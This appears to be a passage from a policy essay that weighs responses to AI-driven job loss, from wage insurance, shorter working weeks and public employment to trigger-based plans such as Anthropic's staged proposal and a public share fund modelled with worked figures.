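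One objection to wage insurance is that it encourages people to take the first job they find, when a longer search might have led to a better one. The American results suggest that this is a minor problem for older workers, who lose a lot by staying unemployed.

Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, is affordable while few people claim it. Suppose 2 per cent of America's 160 million workers start a claim each year, and each receives $5,000 a year for two years. Once two years of claimants overlap, the scheme costs $32 billion a year, or $200 per worker. If 20 per cent start a claim each year, it costs $320 billion, and the 96 million workers who are not claiming would have to pay about $3,300 each. The scheme fails when displaced workers can't find even a lower-paid job, because they have no wage to top up.

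Workers who lose their jobs to automation would still receive unemployment insurance for a while. Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the 2008 recession and the pandemic. But *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that widespread job losses would require other policies too.

### Shorter working weeks

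Suppose five office workers each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the total time their work takes from 200 hours to 160. The employer can dismiss one person or put all five on 32 hours. If the employer shortens the week and raises hourly pay by 25 per cent, everyone takes home as much as before. The workers then gain free time from AI instead of producing more, as Keynes expected.

An employer that gives staff the whole saving from AI, as shorter hours at the same weekly pay, gains nothing and so has no reason to buy the AI. If it keeps part of the saving, the staff have to accept lower weekly pay. Sharing hours also works only between people who can do each other's jobs. For example, a hospital that needs fewer clerks and more surgeons cannot correct that mismatch by giving everyone a four-day week.

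Evidence on cutting working hours without cutting pay is mixed. In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies did this, and 56 of them continued afterwards. These companies had volunteered, so they probably expected it to suit them. In 1982, France made a cut compulsory, reducing its standard week from 40 hours to 39. Most workers kept their weekly pay, which made each hour of work more expensive. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002) estimated that between 2 and 4 per cent of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result.

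Governments can cover part of the lost pay instead. In 2009, when German output fell by about 5 per cent, some 1.5 million people were on subsidised short hours at the peak, and unemployment barely rose. The slump was temporary, and most of these workers later returned to full-time work. In Italy, Giupponi and Landais found that a similar scheme saved jobs in the short run but kept people in unproductive firms when the firms' troubles lasted. AI could well reduce demand for labour permanently.

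If AI did 90 per cent of all work, sharing the rest equally would cut a 40-hour week to four hours, and hourly pay would have to rise tenfold to keep weekly pay the same. No employer would pay that if AI could do the same work for less. Shorter weeks can therefore spread a moderate loss of work across the workforce, but they cannot support people once competition from AI keeps hourly wages low.

### Public jobs before cash payments

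A government can also hire people directly. In the November 2026 essay criticizing the "AI dividend", Sperling argues that full employment should come before cash payments. Sperling thinks supporters of equal payments to everyone underrate the purpose and company people get from work, and overlook how full employment strengthens workers' bargaining power and helps them share in productivity gains. Sperling also argues that the payments would probably use up money that could create jobs in areas where the country has unmet needs, such as care.

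A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost $3.1 trillion a year. At $50,000 per job, including overheads, the same money would pay for 62 million public jobs, more than a third of the present workforce. Ten million jobs would cost $500 billion a year, or about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Casar would fund public jobs with a tax on AI providers, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use.

Sperling's model is the New Deal. When unemployment reached 24.9 per cent in 1933, advisers told President Franklin Roosevelt that sending people cheques could be much cheaper than employing them. He chose jobs anyway, to preserve "their self-respect, their self-reliance and courage and determination". One of his programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, employed young men to plant trees and look after parks and forests.

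*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that taking part in the programme added about a year to the men's lives and 4.6 per cent to their lifetime earnings. It had no effect on wages or employment in the short run, so anyone evaluating it early would have judged it a failure. A randomised trial of the Job Corps, a modern successor, had similar results. Both programmes served young people, who may benefit more from training and steady meals than a redundant accountant of 50 would.

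In the Gulf states, public jobs have become the normal way to earn a living. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees, and they have secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. But many young people have stayed unemployed waiting for a government post instead of taking private work. When oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often repressed protests.

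A public job is also harder to justify once a machine can do it better. If a robot could look after an elderly patient well for a fifth of the cost, the government would be paying the carer mainly for the carer's benefit. That could still be a good use of money where patients want human company. Employing half of today's American workforce in public jobs would cost $4 trillion a year, or 12 per cent of GDP, which a much richer country could afford. Private firms could still own most assets and direct most production, but many more Americans would work for the government, as most employed Kuwaiti citizens do.

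### Whether work is worth preserving for its own sake

If jobs matter only for income, a government could send people money and let machines do the work. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) argues that any choice between a basic income and a job guarantee rests on an assumption, often unstated, about whether people can find meaning outside work.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) determine when a government should subsidise work in an economy where machines push wages down. They would phase work out gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. People who enjoy working could keep doing so and live on a basic income. Enjoyment alone does not justify a subsidy, because people already take it into account when they decide whether to accept a low wage.

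Subsidizing work makes sense if it benefits other people, for example by keeping society politically stable, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them. Suppose a person costs $45,000 a year to employ and AI could do the job for $30,000. If the job is worth $4,000 to other people and the worker overlooks $3,000 of personal benefit, the government should pay up to $7,000 to preserve it. That is less than the $15,000 saved by using AI, so AI should do the job. Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that in the long run, society would do better to provide these benefits in other ways.

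Losing a job can cause severe harm. Chan and colleagues cite a study of plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state. Workers' death rate was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. Other studies find that unemployed people's life satisfaction falls by more than their loss of income explains, although their day-to-day mood may be about as good as that of people with jobs.

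Yet about 70 per cent of people retire with little effect on their well-being, and those who do badly are mostly the 20 to 30 per cent who felt forced to stop. A German study found that unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age and officially counted as retired, although their income and routine hardly changed. This suggests that much of the harm of being out of work comes from having no choice and from the shame of not having a job when others expect you to have one.

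That shame might fade if most people stopped working. In Britain, unemployment hurt people less when their partners or others of the same sex in their region were also unemployed. But the Danish rise in deaths was larger where local unemployment was high, so being unemployed alongside others did not protect people's health. If a society automates unevenly, adults will still be expected to work, but many will be unable to.

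Lottery winners are the closest example of people who no longer need a wage. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working, although many of the Swedes took unpaid leave or cut their hours. Average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million. But the winners' colleagues still had to work, so these studies do not show whether the winners would keep working if nobody needed a wage.

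Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that policy can replace what work provides. Research on retired people partly counters this doubt, since older volunteers report benefits from as little as an hour or two a week. But healthier and more sociable people are more likely to volunteer, retired people can look back on a career, and retirement seems to speed up cognitive decline. Nobody has studied a population that never expected to work, so Posner may be right about the young. For the next decade or two, when some people would lose their jobs but most would keep them, the evidence supports spending extra to keep work available to those who want it.

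### Plans that respond to what happens

The limits of these policies depend on how much work AI can do, so a government has to act without knowing which ones will last. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) argues that the debate is split between reskilling and basic income because the two camps expect incompatible futures. A plan with triggers avoids some of this disagreement, since people with different forecasts can agree in advance on what to do if a given indicator changes.

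Anthropic published such a plan for the United States in June 2026:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used them up, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, wealth funds or basic income, more jobs in care and education |

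The stated aim is to "buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt. Anthropic accepts that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for labour. It also warns that some early measures could do harm later by tying income more closely to employment.

Anthropic sells the technology that would cause the disruption, and the plan is fairly favourable to AI companies. Taxes on AI use appear only in the last stage, for which Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The company does suggest using shares in AI companies to help fund the early investment accounts, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. Its support for slowing displacement at 10 per cent unemployment goes further than one might expect, although it wants the rules to cover every firm, which would protect it from losing business to rivals.

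Unemployment is a weak main trigger for moving a policy plan from one stage to the next. In Restrepo's model of AGI, everyone keeps a job while labour's share of income falls towards zero, so a plan that waited for unemployment to rise would never leave its first stage. Official unemployment figures also leave out people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well, but sets no thresholds for them.

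Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers try out a model of possible futures that the company's economists built. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4 per cent a year by 2030 and unemployment has reached 11.9 per cent. That unemployment rate is less than half the 1933 level, so the country would still be in the plan's middle stage, even though its economy would be growing several times faster than it does now.

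Governments have also used triggers that worked badly. An American programme dating from 1970 is supposed to extend unemployment benefits when a state's jobless rate is high, but its triggers activate late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

### An example with two indicators

A sturdier plan could use the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54, which is about 80 per cent in the United States, and the labour share, taken here as 60 per cent. Each trigger would apply to the average over a year, so that one bad quarter did not set it off:

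| Trigger | What begins |
|---|---|
| None, in force from the start | Wage insurance, help with job search, short courses |
| Employment rate below 77% | Longer unemployment benefits, subsidised short hours, public jobs |
| Labour share below 50% | Companies transfer 2.5% of their shares to a public fund each year |
| Labour share below 40% | The fund pays a dividend to everyone, and wage insurance closes to new claims |

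A bad recession would also set off the employment trigger, but this does no harm because the measures suit a recession too. An ordinary recession does not lower the labour share by ten percentage points, so the share transfers would begin only after a deeper change.

The timing matters a great deal. Suppose the labour share falls by two points a year, from 60 per cent to 30 per cent after 15 years. Workers' income is then lower by 30 per cent of GDP than it would have been at the old share. The next table shows how much of that the fund could replace by year 15, using the earlier formula for its stake, 1 − 0.975^*n*:

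| Share transfers begin | Fund's stake in companies | Fund's income | Part of the lost wages replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 32% | 22% of GDP | 74% |
| When the labour share reaches 50% | 22% | 16% of GDP | 52% |
| When the labour share reaches 40% | 12% | 8% of GDP | 28% |

These figures are on the high side because they assume that all non-labor income goes to companies in the scheme and that the fund receives its full share. Even so, a ten-year delay would cost the public more than half the income it could have received from the fund. Insurance can start only when a trigger is met because it pays out immediately, but a fund needs years to build up its ownership stakes.

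### Whether such plans only postpone the choice

A defender of the dilemma can reply that these policies only delay the decision. If AI eventually does nearly all work, wage insurance, retraining and shorter weeks will stop working one after another, and the country will have to support people without wages. This reply is correct if one accepts premise 1 in full. But the result would not be a new economic system by the tests of ownership and control. With a 22 per cent public stake, private investors would still own most of every company, and markets would still direct production.

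Delaying drastic measures is also useful while nobody knows how much work AI will automate. A country that banned automation now would give up output to prevent job losses that might never happen, and one that took over its companies now would disrupt an economy in which most people still have jobs. Waiting does little harm if the policies used in the meantime help however much AI automates, as job-search assistance does.

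The more serious danger is that a trigger fires and the promised transfers don't follow. Companies would lobby against handing over shares, a government could change how it calculates the labour share, and a legislature can repeal any promise an earlier one made. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse implies that workers would by then have little power to insist on the transfers. Starting small transfers before any trigger fires would reduce this risk, because a payment people already receive, like Alaska's dividend, is harder to cancel than one they have only been promised.
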